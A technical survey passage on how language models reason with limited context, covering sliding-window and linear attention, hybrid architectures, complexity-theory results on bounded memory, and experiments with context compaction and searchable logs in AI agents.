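After the first stage of training, the windowed models are less accurate than the one with full attention. Reinforcement learning removes this gap for the two larger windows and shrinks it from 18 points to about 5 for the smallest. The windowed models also train faster. In the time that full attention takes for 900 steps, the 4,000-token model can do about 1,400.

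The 4,000-token model is the most informative case because four out of five of its correct AIME 2024 solutions were longer than its window. More than half of the 8,000-token model's correct solutions fit inside its window, so the window hardly constrained them. Averaging five benchmarks hides some of the 4,000-token model's remaining loss in accuracy. With similar training time, it scores 46.4% on AIME 2025, compared with 50.2% for full attention, and makes up the difference on easier contests.

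Liu and colleagues argue that much of the original gap came from the training examples. Full-attention models had written them and could refer back to something 20,000 tokens earlier, which a windowed model can't imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own successful attempts, all of them written within the window. To measure the difference, they defined the locality of a trace as

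L(w) = 1 − average of [ p(next token | everything so far) − p(next token | last w tokens) ]

where a separate full-attention model supplies the probabilities p. If the last w tokens predict the next one as well as the whole trace does, L is 1. For w = 2,048 and traces of similar length, the full-attention model's solutions scored 94.1% and those of the 2,000-token model 97.7%.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by training fresh models on correct solutions of matched length. The model with a 4,000-token window scored 6.4 points below the full-attention model when the solutions came from a full-attention model, but only 0.7 points below when they came from a windowed model. The windowed solutions also improved the full-attention model's score from 55.5% to 57.5%, so they seem easier to learn from in general.

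The models also appear to learn to restate the task as a reminder. Liu and colleagues included an instruction in some questions to add 7,898 to the final answer, then looked for that number in the traces. It appeared mostly near the end of the full-attention model's traces, but throughout those of the 2,000-token model. They present this as an illustration rather than proof.

These results cover small models and maths. A 4-billion-parameter model with a 12,000-token window ended 1 point behind full attention. Long inputs are much harder because the window drops the input along with the reasoning. The model with a 4,000-token window found a fact in 16,000 tokens of text 32% of the time, compared with 100% for full attention.

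### A fixed-size memory instead of a window

Some architectures keep no list of recent tokens. They fold every token into an internal memory whose size never changes, usually called the state. Linear attention is the easiest version to derive from ordinary attention, which has to keep every key k because each new query q needs its own exp(q·k). Linear attention replaces the exponential with a product φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is some function applied to the query and the key separately. The model can then add up the keys and values before it knows the query:

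S ← S + φ(k)ᵀv

z ← z + φ(k)

output = φ(q)S / φ(q)·z

S is a table of numbers, z is a list of numbers used to make the weights add up to one, and v is the token's value. After each update, the model can discard k and v. According to *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026), a head whose vectors have d numbers needs a state of d² + d numbers. For d = 128, that is 16,512 numbers, about as many as an ordinary cache stores for 65 tokens.

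State-space models such as Mamba also carry a fixed-size state from token to token. Each update scales down the old state's values before adding the new token, and in Mamba the amount of scaling depends on the token, so the model can learn what to keep. A window keeps recent tokens exactly and drops the rest, while a state keeps an inexact mixture of all the tokens so far. What goes into the state has to be selected before later tokens show which information is needed.

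Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026), in *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention*, compared sliding-window and linear attention in models that originally used full attention. The windowed versions had no extra training and kept the first four tokens as attention sinks. The linear versions came from earlier projects that had converted the same models with further training. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and includes only the best linear version of each model.

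| Model | Full attention | Window of 512 | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.1 | 46.6 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75.6 | 41.7 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 75.1 | 52.8 | 44.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.0 | 58.8 | 17.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.8 | 49.2 | 0.6 |

The window does better than the linear version in every row of the table, but neither method would be acceptable for most of these models. The linear versions did better on the programming test HumanEval, where some beat the window. On RULER, which tests retrieval from long texts, the 512-token window scored between 18% and 27%, while full attention scored 98% or more.

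The windows in this comparison are much smaller than those in the reasoning experiments. They also protect only four tokens of the prompt, so the question can drop out while the model is still working. With a 64-token window, four of the five models scored under 1% on GSM8K. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues conclude that a window is the better choice when there is little money for retraining. They don't test hybrids that keep full attention in some layers, or linear models trained from scratch, which they say could come closer.

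### Why laboratories keep some full attention

Large models usually compromise with hybrids, which use full attention in only some layers. DeLise and Cromelin describe two. Nvidia's Nemotron-H uses Mamba for most of its sequence-mixing layers, with full attention at intervals. Meta's Muse Glimmer repeats a pattern of three layers with 2,048-token windows followed by one layer with full attention. GPT-OSS, which did well in the Delethink loop, also alternates between windows and full attention. These models don't have constant memory, because their full-attention layers store every token. In Muse Glimmer's layout, once the windows are full, the cache grows about a quarter as fast as it would with full attention in every layer.

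The Chinese company MiniMax has given the most detailed public account of going back to full attention. Its MiniMax-Text-01 mixed full attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention, but the later M2 model uses full attention in every layer. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Sun, the head of M2's pretraining, writes that the hybrid matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at larger scale was clearly worse at reasoning that connects several pieces of information. The team built new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it passed them, but couldn't be sure that the tests would predict performance in still larger models.

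Sun also gives practical reasons. In theory, linear attention takes less compute than full attention after a few thousand tokens, but its software is less mature and its state is more sensitive to rounding errors. Providers also save money by reusing the cache for text that several requests share, and by having a small model draft tokens for the large one to check. A KV cache suits both because the software can cut it back to any earlier token, whereas linear attention's state mixes the tokens together, so the software has to save copies of it along the way.

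MiniMax also tried replacing some of M2's full attention with sliding windows. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports the scores of both versions after they were trained on examples.

| Benchmark | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 75.3 | 72.7 |
| SWE-verified (fixing software bugs) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-Bench retail (customer service) | 62.3 | 67.5 |
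| τ²-Bench telecom (customer service) | 32.5 | 21.0 |

The full-attention and windowed versions score the same on AIME, the benchmark behind most claims for bounded-context reasoning. A laboratory that tested only contest maths would therefore have seen no reason to keep full attention. The windowed version's losses were largest on tasks with more than 32,000 tokens of context. In an earlier test on the pretrained models, both versions scored 99% at finding common words in 32,000 tokens of text, but at 128,000 tokens full attention scored 90% and the windowed version 72%.

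These results could understate how well windows can work, for two reasons. First, MiniMax added the windows to a model already trained with full attention, and Sun explains that the heads that retrieve earlier text form early in pretraining and hardly change afterwards. A model trained with windows from the start might distribute retrieval differently. Second, the published scores were measured before reinforcement learning. That stage closed most of the gap for Liu and colleagues, although their result was for maths and may not extend to tasks that depend on long inputs.

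Other evidence also suggests that retrieval is the main reason to keep attention layers. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) finds that linear layers are unreliable at recalling a stated fact even after only about 4,000 tokens of intervening text. Its accuracy tests don't show whether the model fails to store the fact or fails to read it back. But more full attention doesn't always improve retrieval. In the hybrid model in *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026), raising the share of full-attention layers to half improved maths scores but lowered the long-context retrieval score.

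Converting a finished model to a good hybrid can also take nearly as much training data as training a new one. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) cites an 8-billion-parameter hybrid that reasons well over long contexts. Half of its attention is still full attention, and the conversion took 150 billion training tokens, close to the 160 billion that a standard rule of thumb recommends for training a model of that size from scratch.

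MiniMax has since changed its approach again. In May 2026, VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reported that M2's successor would use sparse attention, in which each token reads only some of the earlier ones. The whole history usually stays in memory, so this is not a move towards constant memory.

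## What can a model with bounded context compute in principle?

Several theorems published since 2025 show that a model with bounded context can, in principle, solve any problem whose working memory fits in that context, however many steps the solution takes. The theorems assume that the model makes no mistakes and always keeps the right text, so real models may fall well short of this limit.

### Time and space

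Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, usually measures it on a Turing machine. This imaginary device has a long tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. The machine has a fixed number of states and is in one of them at each step. A table of rules uses the current state and the symbol under the head to determine which symbol to write, which state comes next and which way the head moves. With enough tape, Turing machines can compute anything that ordinary computers can. A system that can compute anything a Turing machine can is called Turing-complete.

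The machine's time is the number of steps it takes, and its space is the number of cells it uses. Both usually grow with n, the length of the input. Space can't exceed time by more than the length of the input, because the head reaches at most one new cell per step. But space can be far smaller than time, because the machine can overwrite old cells. For example, it can count past a billion in binary with thirty cells.

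SPACE[s(n)] is the set of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can decide using at most a constant times s(n) cells. P contains the problems that can be decided in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and PSPACE contains those that can be decided in polynomial space. Every problem in P is also in PSPACE, and theorists widely conjecture that PSPACE is larger. A proof that the two are equal would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. That question was still open on 3 December, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

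### Deleting finished work

In full-context reasoning, memory use grows as fast as running time. *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by deleting finished intermediate work. The model writes one marker before a piece of intermediate work, another between the work and its result, and a third after the result. When the third marker appears, the software deletes the work and the markers but keeps the result. One piece of intermediate work can contain others.

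Their main theorem is that for any Turing machine, some fixed-size transformer can reproduce its output in this way. If the machine takes T steps and uses S tape cells on a given input, the model writes on the order of T tokens and needs a context on the order of S tokens.

In the proof, each token of working records one step of the machine: the new state, the new symbol and the direction of the move. Together these records determine what is on the tape. The model can therefore replace them with a summary that contains the current tape, the position of the head and the machine's state. For a summary s(x) of a text x to count as complete, it has to satisfy

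next token after s(x) = next token after x

and keep doing so as the reasoning continues. Cao and Xie's ideal for a carryover is an approximate version of the same condition.

The model also has to summarise at the right times. If it did so after every step, the context would stay short, but the model might write S tokens of summary for each step, or T × S in all. If it waited too long, the context would grow. Yang and colleagues have it summarise as soon as the text is more than twice as long as the summary that would replace it. The context then peaks at about 3S tokens, 2S of old text and S of new summary. If summary i has sᵢ tokens and follows kᵢ new steps, the rule also means that

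sᵢ < (sᵢ₋₁ + kᵢ)/2

Adding these inequalities over the whole run shows that the summaries total fewer than T + n tokens. A computation with a billion steps and 1,000 cells would therefore take about two billion tokens, with a context of about 3,000 tokens. Full-context reasoning would need a context of a billion tokens.

A corollary is that when the context can grow polynomially with the length of the question, PENCIL can solve every problem in PSPACE, while ordinary chain of thought can solve only those in P. Ordinary chain of thought has this limit because a polynomial context holds only polynomially many tokens, and a transformer computes each of them in polynomial time. Deletion removes the limit on how many tokens the model can generate, but a problem that takes exponentially many steps still takes exponentially many tokens.

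Yang and colleagues tested the idea on three kinds of problem. In SAT, the task is to decide whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each variable to true or false. QBF is a harder version in which the formula must hold for every value of some variables. In Einstein's puzzle, the task is to work out who owns the fish from clues about a row of houses. The researchers trained transformers with 10 or 25 million parameters and a 2,048-token context to imitate exact search algorithms. The table shows accuracy in percent on the largest problems of each kind.

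| Problem | Longest text, nothing deleted | Longest text, PENCIL | Accuracy, nothing deleted | Accuracy, PENCIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, 10 variables | 13,804 | 2,507 | 50 | 100 |
| QBF, 10 variables | 151,661 | 649 | 73 | 100 |
| Einstein's puzzle, 5 houses | 151,192 | 3,335 | 25 | 97 |

The models that deleted nothing had little chance on these problems, because the software cut their text to 2,048 tokens. The results are therefore better evidence that PENCIL saves memory than that it improves reasoning. But when Yang and colleagues lifted the limit for QBF problems with three to six variables, PENCIL still learned faster for the same amount of attention computation.

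### A window as large as the problem's memory

A plain sliding window can do without PENCIL's deletion rule. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, study transformers with a fixed number of parameters and a fixed number of bits for each. Every new token depends only on the tokens in the window. If WINDOW[s(n)] is the set of yes-or-no problems that such models can decide with a window on the order of s(n) tokens, then

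WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)] whenever s(n) ≥ n

The condition is there because the window has to hold the whole question at the start.

Li and Wang prove that a model with a window of s(n) tokens can compute only what a Turing machine can compute in space proportional to s(n). Their proof describes a machine that simulates the model. It keeps the last s(n) tokens on its tape and works out the next token in a scratch area of similar size. It then adds that token, erases the oldest one and clears the scratch area, so the tape never gets longer, however long the model reasons. Reusing cached vectors doesn't get around this limit, because in a model of fixed size and precision, the vectors for s(n) tokens also fit in space proportional to s(n).

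The other direction requires the model to simulate a Turing machine even though it can't go back and overwrite a cell. The proof uses a Post machine, which has a queue instead of a tape. At each step it removes a symbol from the front of the queue and adds one at the back. It can simulate a tape by storing the tape's symbols in the queue and cycling through them, changing only the one under the head.

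A sliding window works like this queue. The transformer needs only one layer with one attention head. Attention fetches the tape symbol from the oldest token in the window, and the newest token supplies the machine's state. The layer's feedforward network then applies the machine's rule to produce the next token. The model keeps its memory by copying all of it before it leaves the window. Liu and colleagues saw a less extreme form of this restating in their windowed models.

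The copying is slow because the model may have to go through the entire tape to carry out one step. A computation of t(n) steps with s(n) cells of memory therefore takes on the order of t(n) × s(n) tokens. With 8,000 cells, a million steps could take 8 billion tokens.

In December 2025, Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, greatly reduced this overhead by using many queues of different lengths. The symbols near the head stay in short queues that come round quickly, and the rest wait in longer ones. The model moves blocks between queues only occasionally. Each step of the Turing machine then takes on the order of

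s(n)^(6k/K)

tokens, where k is the number of tapes the machine has and K is the number of layers times the number of heads per layer. A network with the shape of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B has K = 28 × 12 = 336. For a machine with two tapes and a memory of 8,000, the formula gives a factor of about 1.4 instead of 8,000, leaving out constants that could be large. As of June 2026, constructions with constant size and precision still needed several tokens per step, according to *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026).

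In all of these constructions, the context has to grow with the memory a problem needs, not the time it takes, and the two can differ greatly. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that any t-step computation on a Turing machine can run in space on the order of √(t log t). For a billion steps, that is roughly 170,000 cells, again leaving out a constant. The lower-memory computation may take far more than t steps.

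### Sudoku needs only the current path

Depth-first search solves a Sudoku by filling empty squares one at a time and backing up when no digit fits. It may try millions of combinations, but at any moment it needs only the clues and the digits on its current path. If it always tries digits in ascending order, it doesn't need a list of failures, because a 4 in a square means 1, 2 and 3 have been ruled out there. The grid has 81 squares, so this record fits in a few hundred tokens, whereas full-context reasoning would also keep every dead end.

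Most earlier proofs assume that attention puts all its weight on the best-matching tokens, and many need more precise numbers as the text gets longer. Real models spread their attention over all tokens and round their numbers to 16 bits or fewer. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) proved that transformers that do both can still simulate a Turing machine using summaries, with on the order of t + n tokens in total and on the order of s tokens in each chunk. They used Sudoku to test this more realistic version of the theory.

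In exchange, the network's depth and width have to grow, but only with the logarithm of the memory for summarised reasoning and the logarithm of the time for full-context reasoning. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that an ordinary 16-bit format would be precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. If the theory is a good guide to training, a full-context model that fails on long searches should benefit from more layers but not from greater precision.

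They trained small transformers to imitate a depth-first Sudoku solver. The summarising version wrote 512 tokens of working between summaries, and each summary recorded the solver's state. It learned the algorithm well with only six layers. A full-context model of the same size, trained on puzzles that took up to 16,384 tokens, began to fail well before that length. An eight-layer full-context model performed well, but switching the six-layer one from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference.

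A larger summarising model with 12 layers was trained only on puzzles that took the solver at most 4,096 tokens. It solved 99.96% of 10,000 random test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest, which took between 1 million and 9 million tokens each. Even the shortest solution among those 100 is more than 240 times as long as any in the training data. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that hard puzzles need no more memory than easy ones, so every chunk looks much like those the model was trained on.

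A run of a million tokens includes about 2,000 summaries. If errors occur independently, a 92% success rate on runs of at least that length means fewer than one fatal error in 20,000 chunks. These summaries have a fixed format, and the training examples specify exactly what belongs in them. Summaries of ordinary mathematical reasoning are unlikely to be as reliable.

### Less memory can mean far more recomputation

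Some problems can also be solved with little memory, but only by taking enormously more time. One example is deciding whether a graph of N points joined by one-way links has a route from A to B. Breadth-first search starts at A, marks all the points one link away, then all those two links away, and so on. It needs memory for a mark on every point and a list of points still to explore. With 1,024 points, it checks at most about a million links.

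Savitch's algorithm, from 1970, determines whether there is a route from A to B without recording which points it has visited. It tries each point in turn as a halfway point M and checks whether there is a short enough route from A to M and another from M to B. It does each of these checks in the same way, halving the allowed length every time. For 1,024 points, there are ten levels of halving. Each level stores only three points of 10 bits each, so the whole search needs about 300 bits. But each level multiplies the work by up to 2 × 1,024, so the worst case is 2,048¹⁰, or about 10³³, steps.

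When a graph is written out in the question, it already takes up more context than the marks would, so breadth-first search is the obvious choice. The trade-off becomes serious when a short set of rules defines a huge graph. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, each arrangement of the boxes and the player is a point and each move is a link. The number of arrangements grows exponentially with the size of the warehouse, so there are soon too many to mark. Savitch's method would fit in a modest context, but it would take far too long to finish on any sizeable puzzle.

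Practical search programs therefore use extra memory to save time. The leading type of SAT solver, conflict-driven clause learning, records a new constraint at each dead end so that it doesn't repeat the mistake. A model with a small context can't keep a long list of these constraints, so it may explore the same dead ends repeatedly. In *PENCIL*, Yang and colleagues used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that ordinary chain of thought needs exponential length for SAT. A new algorithm has since refuted that hypothesis, but Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that the algorithm will never beat conflict-driven clause learning in practice.

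### Storing paused work outside the context

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, proved that no method confined to a single sequence can solve problems outside SPACE(S) with a context of size S. Summaries reach that limit, so a method can have a theoretical advantage over them only if it stores text outside that sequence.

Their recursive models do this by pausing one piece of reasoning, solving a subproblem in a fresh context and then returning to the original with only the answer. PENCIL keeps the paused text in the context, but here the software stores it elsewhere until the model needs it again. If subproblems can be nested without limit, contexts of length on the order of S are enough for any problem that takes up to 2^O(S) steps, where O(S) means a constant times S. The number of paused contexts can grow exponentially with S, so total memory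 is far from constant. The basic method doesn't save the answers to subproblems, so it may solve the same one many times.

Yang and colleagues compared the methods by training small transformers to reproduce an exact solver's search of Go positions on a 4×4 board. On positions like those in training, the recursive model reproduced the full search 91.8% of the time, compared with 73.4% for full-context reasoning and 71.0% for PENCIL. On positions that needed longer searches than any in training, the recursive model scored 38.5%, full-context reasoning 1.0% and PENCIL 5.6%. PENCIL's low score on longer searches shows that deleting old text doesn't guarantee the kind of extrapolation seen in Sudoku.

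### A fixed context has finitely many contents

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a context of 8,000 tokens can hold 100,000⁸⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰, different texts. Suppose the model always picks the most probable token and the current context alone determines the next context. If the model doesn't finish within 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, some context must occur twice. The model then repeats everything that followed the first occurrence, so it never stops.

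Picking tokens at random can break such a loop, because the same context can lead to different continuations. The set of possible contexts is still finite, and *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) describes a language model's inference as an equivalent Markov chain with finitely many states. No practical run would come close to 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, so this doesn't usefully limit thinking length, but it does mean that extra time can't make up for missing memory indefinitely.

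*Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (Zhang, 2026) proves a similar limit for models that run the same layers repeatedly over a small set of internal vectors while the question stays readable. Repeating the layers more times adds computation time but almost no memory. If the vectors hold only polylogarithmically many bits (some power of log n, where n is the length of the question), the model can't solve the hardest problems in P, such as evaluating an arbitrary logic circuit. This depends on the unproven assumption that some problems in P need more than polylogarithmic space. The same reasoning should apply to a text-based method that carries over very little text compared with the length of the question.

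### What the theorems leave out

A deployed model has a fixed context window, but most of these theorems let the window or the precision grow with the input. Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that such results, including the window theorem, describe a family of models, one for each input length, and don't show that any single model is Turing-complete. Li and Wang keep the weights the same for every input length, but must lengthen the window and adjust the position encoding by a formula.

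The surrounding software greatly affects what a model with a given window size can compute. Cui and colleagues consider inputs longer than the window. If the software feeds in the input piece by piece and the model summarises as it goes, the whole system has constant memory, so it can't even check whether two strings of arbitrary length are the same. If the software instead keeps the overflow in an external queue, and the model reads from the front and adds to the back, the system is as powerful as a Turing machine whose space grows linearly with the input.

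Fixed precision also limits models that reason with their full context. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that no single fixed-precision transformer can do arithmetic correctly on expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought. Rounding makes position encodings repeat and turns very small attention weights into zeros. They also prove that an agent made of such transformers, simple tools and an external memory is Turing-complete. For someone choosing a context size, the resource bounds matter more than whether a model is Turing-complete, because a real task has a finite length and the bounds roughly indicate how much memory it needs.

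A larger gap is that the theorems prove suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Brösamle and Eckstein note that transformers are hard to train even on some simple automaton tasks that they can express in theory. The successful experiments with PENCIL, Sudoku and Go all used step-by-step examples from exact solvers, which specified what to keep and what to delete. A model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers has to learn this without such examples, and for open-ended reasoning nobody can specify in advance which facts later steps will depend on.

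Even exact examples don't ensure that a model learns the intended program. In the Go experiment, the full-context model gave the right result for 96.9% of positions, but only 81.6% of its attempts had both the right result and a valid search. The figures were 96.5% and 90.6% for PENCIL, and 99.2% and 96.9% for the recursive model. Yang and colleagues explain that on such a small board, with only two possible answers, a model can get the result right through shortcuts or a faulty search.

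## On which tasks does forgetting lower accuracy?

Forgetting lowers accuracy when a later step needs information that the model can no longer see and can't easily get back. Models that delete old text do worse on large crosswords, some programming problems, and questions about exact details in long records. In experiments with agents, letting the model look up what it deleted recovers much of the lost accuracy. Models also make mistakes when they can see the whole history.

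### Crosswords

To find out where Delethink fails, Aghajohari and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on crosswords from CrossWordBench. The clues stay in context as part of the question, but the answers found so far exist only in the reasoning, so the model loses them unless it writes them out again. The model had not been trained with Delethink and worked in chunks of 16,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of words it got right.

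| Grid | Full context | Chunked |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 32.7 | 32.2 |
| 14 × 14 | 24.2 | 19.7 |

The two methods do equally well on the small crossword grid. On the large grid, the chunked model gets about a fifth fewer words right, and the gap is wider with 8,000-token chunks. Losing a word is especially harmful in a crossword because its letters would have helped the model solve the words that cross it.

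The partly filled grid itself seems unlikely to exceed the 8,000-token carryover, though Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that the grid and its entries can. A 14 × 14 grid has 196 cells, so a full copy would take about 400 tokens, allowing two per cell for a letter and a separator. Notes on unsolved clues would take more room, but even sixty clues with ten candidate answers each, at five tokens per candidate, would need only 3,000 tokens.

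A chunked model can lose information for two reasons. The information may be too large for the carryover, in which case only a larger context or outside storage will help. Or it may fit easily, but the model doesn't restate it before the software deletes it. The crossword result looks like the second kind of failure. To keep the grid, the model would have to copy it out about every 8,000 tokens, which would add about 5% to its output. A model that wasn't trained to work in chunks never needed to do this, because everything it wrote during training stayed in view.

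The poorer result with 8,000-token chunks fits this explanation. The carryover of 4,000 tokens could still hold the grid ten times over, but the model would have to copy it twice as often. The result would also fit the model needing space for a lot of unfinished work. Counting how many of the words found so far appear in each carryover would help to decide between the two explanations, as would telling the model to copy the grid before each reset. Aghajohari and colleagues report neither test, and they didn't train a model on crosswords.

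### Code that the model leaves and comes back to

Prefix Sliding comes close to full-context accuracy on maths and science with a window of 4,096 tokens, but it needs at least 16,384 on LiveCodeBench. Muennighoff and colleagues read some of the attempts and think this is because the model starts to write a function in the middle of its reasoning, then continues its reasoning in code comments, sometimes for thousands of tokens. By the time it returns to the code, the start of the function may have left the window.

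Here the information would fairly clearly fit, since the opening lines of a function take up perhaps a hundred tokens and the model could repeat them before continuing. Muennighoff and colleagues expect that reinforcement learning with the window in place would teach the model to change how it writes comments. They also suggest letting the model move important text into the protected prefix. They tested neither idea, but the first is plausible because Liu and colleagues' windowed models seemed to learn to restate their instructions.

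The R1-Distill models kept their LiveCodeBench scores in Delethink's 8,000-token chunks, although only 4,000 tokens carried over at each reset. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that the amount of context needed depends on how a model organizes its writing as well as on the task.

### Why agents have more to lose

An agent is a model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a search engine or a command line, reads the result and decides what to do next. The software that runs this loop is called a harness. A model that loses an intermediate result in a maths problem can usually derive it again from the question. But an agent can't recover the contents of a file or the output of an experiment by reasoning, so it has to read the file or run the experiment again, if it still can.

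Large tool results also cause problems. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that a model can never see all of a file longer than its window, and that reading one pushes everything else out of the window. They suggest that models could learn to read files in pieces, or that the harness could hold back outputs above a certain size. Instructions that a user adds partway through a task are also difficult to handle, because storing them in the prefix makes it keep growing, while any left in the window eventually disappear.

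Most agent harnesses handle long histories with compaction. When the history fills a set share of the context window, a model summarises it, and the agent continues from its instructions, the summary and usually a few recent events. This is a reset with a summary that covers tool calls and their results as well as reasoning.

Products differ considerably in when they compact. *CTXAgent* (2026) ran the same multi-problem sessions in different coding harnesses. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, reached a context of 277,000 tokens without compacting. With a million-token window, the context reached 688,000 tokens, and the session cost 53% more for the same answers. OpenAI's Codex, with a 200,000-token window, compacted once or twice per session, at about 145,000 tokens.

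The paper's own harness lets the model choose when to compact. With Opus 5.5, the context stayed below 80,000 tokens. The model compacted three or four times per session, always between problems, and wrote summaries of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The end of a problem is a good time to forget, since most of the working is no longer needed. But frequent compaction can cost more. With OpenAI's Sol model, the harness produced 2.4 times as much output as Codex on these sessions. On a much longer session it produced five times as much and cost $26.29, compared with $12.14 for Codex.

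### Letting the model decide what to delete

Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, tested whether models make better decisions about compaction than fixed rules do. They used NOOA, Nvidia's open-source harness, in two modes:

- **Harness-driven.** When the context is 80% full, the harness has a model summarise the earlier history. It keeps the initial instructions and the ten most recent events word for word.
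- **Model-driven.** The model can see how full its context is and can replace any range of events with a summary that it writes itself. Its instructions tell it to consider this only when the context is 85% full. The harness archives the original events under numbered tags, and the model can call them back.

Both modes used the same four models, the same tasks and the same hard context limits, from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. If a request was too long, the harness dropped the oldest events and tried again. After three failures, the attempt counted as wrong. The main benchmark was OfficeQA Pro v2, which has 90 questions about US federal receipts and spending. The agent has to find the answers in a large collection of documents, so its context fills up quickly.

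With a limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 21% in the harness-driven mode and 56% in the model-driven mode, a difference of about 31 questions. This difference is far too large to be noise, and it shows that accuracy can depend heavily on the method of deletion at the same context limit. The model-driven mode's advantage shrank as the limit rose. It was also much smaller on MLE-bench Lite, a set of 22 machine-learning competitions, and appeared only at the tightest limits. Devoto and colleagues think those tasks probably need much less context.

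However, the two modes differ in more than whether the model or the harness chooses what to delete. Devoto and colleagues describe an archive only for the model-driven mode, and GPT-6.1 Sol went back to archived events after at least 19% of its compactions. The rule of keeping ten recent events may also work badly at small limits, because ten long documents can take up most of a 32,000-token context. Part of the gain could therefore come from the archive, and part from replacing a rule designed for larger contexts. A version in which the harness chose what to delete but the model could still retrieve it would help separate these effects.

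Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro gained less from the model-driven mode than GPT-6.1 Sol did. With a 32,000-token context limit, the model-driven mode raised Kimi K3's score only from 41% to 43% compared with the harness-driven mode, but it reduced the input tokens processed by 41%. With a 64,000-token limit, Kimi K3 scored 57% in the model-driven mode and 52% in the harness-driven mode. Claude Opus 5.5 did worse in the model-driven mode until the limit was large. It compacted its context in only 4% of tasks, compared with 42% to 53% for the other models, and when warned that its context was nearly full, it usually stopped working and gave an answer.

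The experiment also gives some direct evidence about forgetting too soon. Devoto and colleagues removed the instruction to wait until the context was 85% full. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3 then typically first compacted its context when it was 29% full, instead of 84%. DeepSeek V4 Pro also compacted much earlier. At limits of 128,000 tokens and above, both models scored about 8 points lower than they did in the harness-driven mode. The accuracy of GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 did not change similarly, although Opus also compacted early. Devoto and colleagues call this habit of compacting early "context anxiety" and suggest that it may come from training that penalises long attempts.

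Models differ in how well they manage their own context, and Devoto and colleagues don't know how the four models were trained. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that the value of compaction in coding depends on both the size of the window and the strength of the model. It tested windows from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens with models of three sizes from two families.

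Editing the middle of a context normally requires recomputing the KV cache for everything after the edit. Devoto and colleagues also tried reusing the old cache for unchanged text, which saved 4% to 15% of the computation for reading each request, with no measurable loss of accuracy. Like the cached notes in *MEMENTO*, the reused vectors could carry information from the deleted text.

### Keeping a log that the model can search

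*Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) introduces GrepMem, which stores an agent's full history outside its context. The agent summarises its history and restarts whenever the context is nearly full, while the harness adds every message and tool result, word for word, to a plain text file. After the first such compaction, the agent can search this file for a pattern of characters, as programmers do with the grep command. The search tool returns the matching lines a page at a time, or just the number of matches.

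Yang and colleagues compared GrepMem with four other strategies. For each strategy, they trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-9B with the same reinforcement-learning recipe and data, a context of 32,768 tokens and nearly the same limits on interaction. In the research tasks, up to ten replies that only searched the log didn't count towards GrepMem's limit, and the MemGPT-style agent had a similar allowance.

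The table shows accuracy after training, in percent. "Summaries only" is GrepMem's loop without the log. "Masking" hides old tool results but keeps the model's own text. The MemGPT-style agent has a notepad, an archive and a searchable message history.

| Strategy | Research questions | Questions about agent histories | Exact values | Service logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 38.1 | 45.2 | 13.9 | 6.6 |
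| Masking | 34.8 | 44.9 | 20.7 | 6.6 |
| MemGPT-style | 39.9 | 45.4 | 99.9 | 50.0 |
| GrepMem | 46.9 | 46.1 | 97.4 | 95.3 |

The last two columns come from ContextBench, in which the agent reads a long stream of records or log entries and only then gets 24 questions about them. Some require the exact value stored under a key, and others require finding or counting log entries that meet a condition. The streams are between 33,000 and 968,000 tokens long. Unlike the crossword grid, this information can't fit in the context. The longest streams are about thirty times the size of the context, so even a perfect summariser would have to leave out most of the records, and the agent doesn't know in advance which ones it will need.

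Training on similar tasks doesn't explain GrepMem's advantage. About 15% of the training episodes resembled ContextBench, but before any of this training, GrepMem already scored 93.9% on exact values and 75.0% on service logs, while the strategies without a searchable history scored below 14% on both.

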